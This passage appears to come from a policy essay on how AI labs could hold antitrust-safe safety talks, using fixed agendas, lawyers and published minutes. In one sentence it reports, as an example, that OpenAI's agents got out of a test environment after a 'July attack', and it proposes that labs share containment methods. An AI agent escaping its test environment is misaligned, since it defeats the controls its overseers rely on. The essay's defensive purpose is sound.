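*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, Washington Monthly, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Its view of the companies' motives is hard to prove, and a lab could sincerely want to reduce a danger while also hoping to slow its competitors. However, the legal case for holding talks does not depend on anyone's motives.

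The accord's signatories could use a fixed agenda, antitrust lawyers in the room and published minutes to keep discussion of safety methods separate from business plans. A member with urgent concerns about an unreleased model could tell the government privately instead of announcing its launch plans to the group.

After the July attack, for example, every lab needs to know how OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment. The companies could meet to compare ways to keep agents inside, publish the methods that worked, and let each lab choose among them. If someone then asked when the others planned to resume training, the lawyers should stop the discussion.
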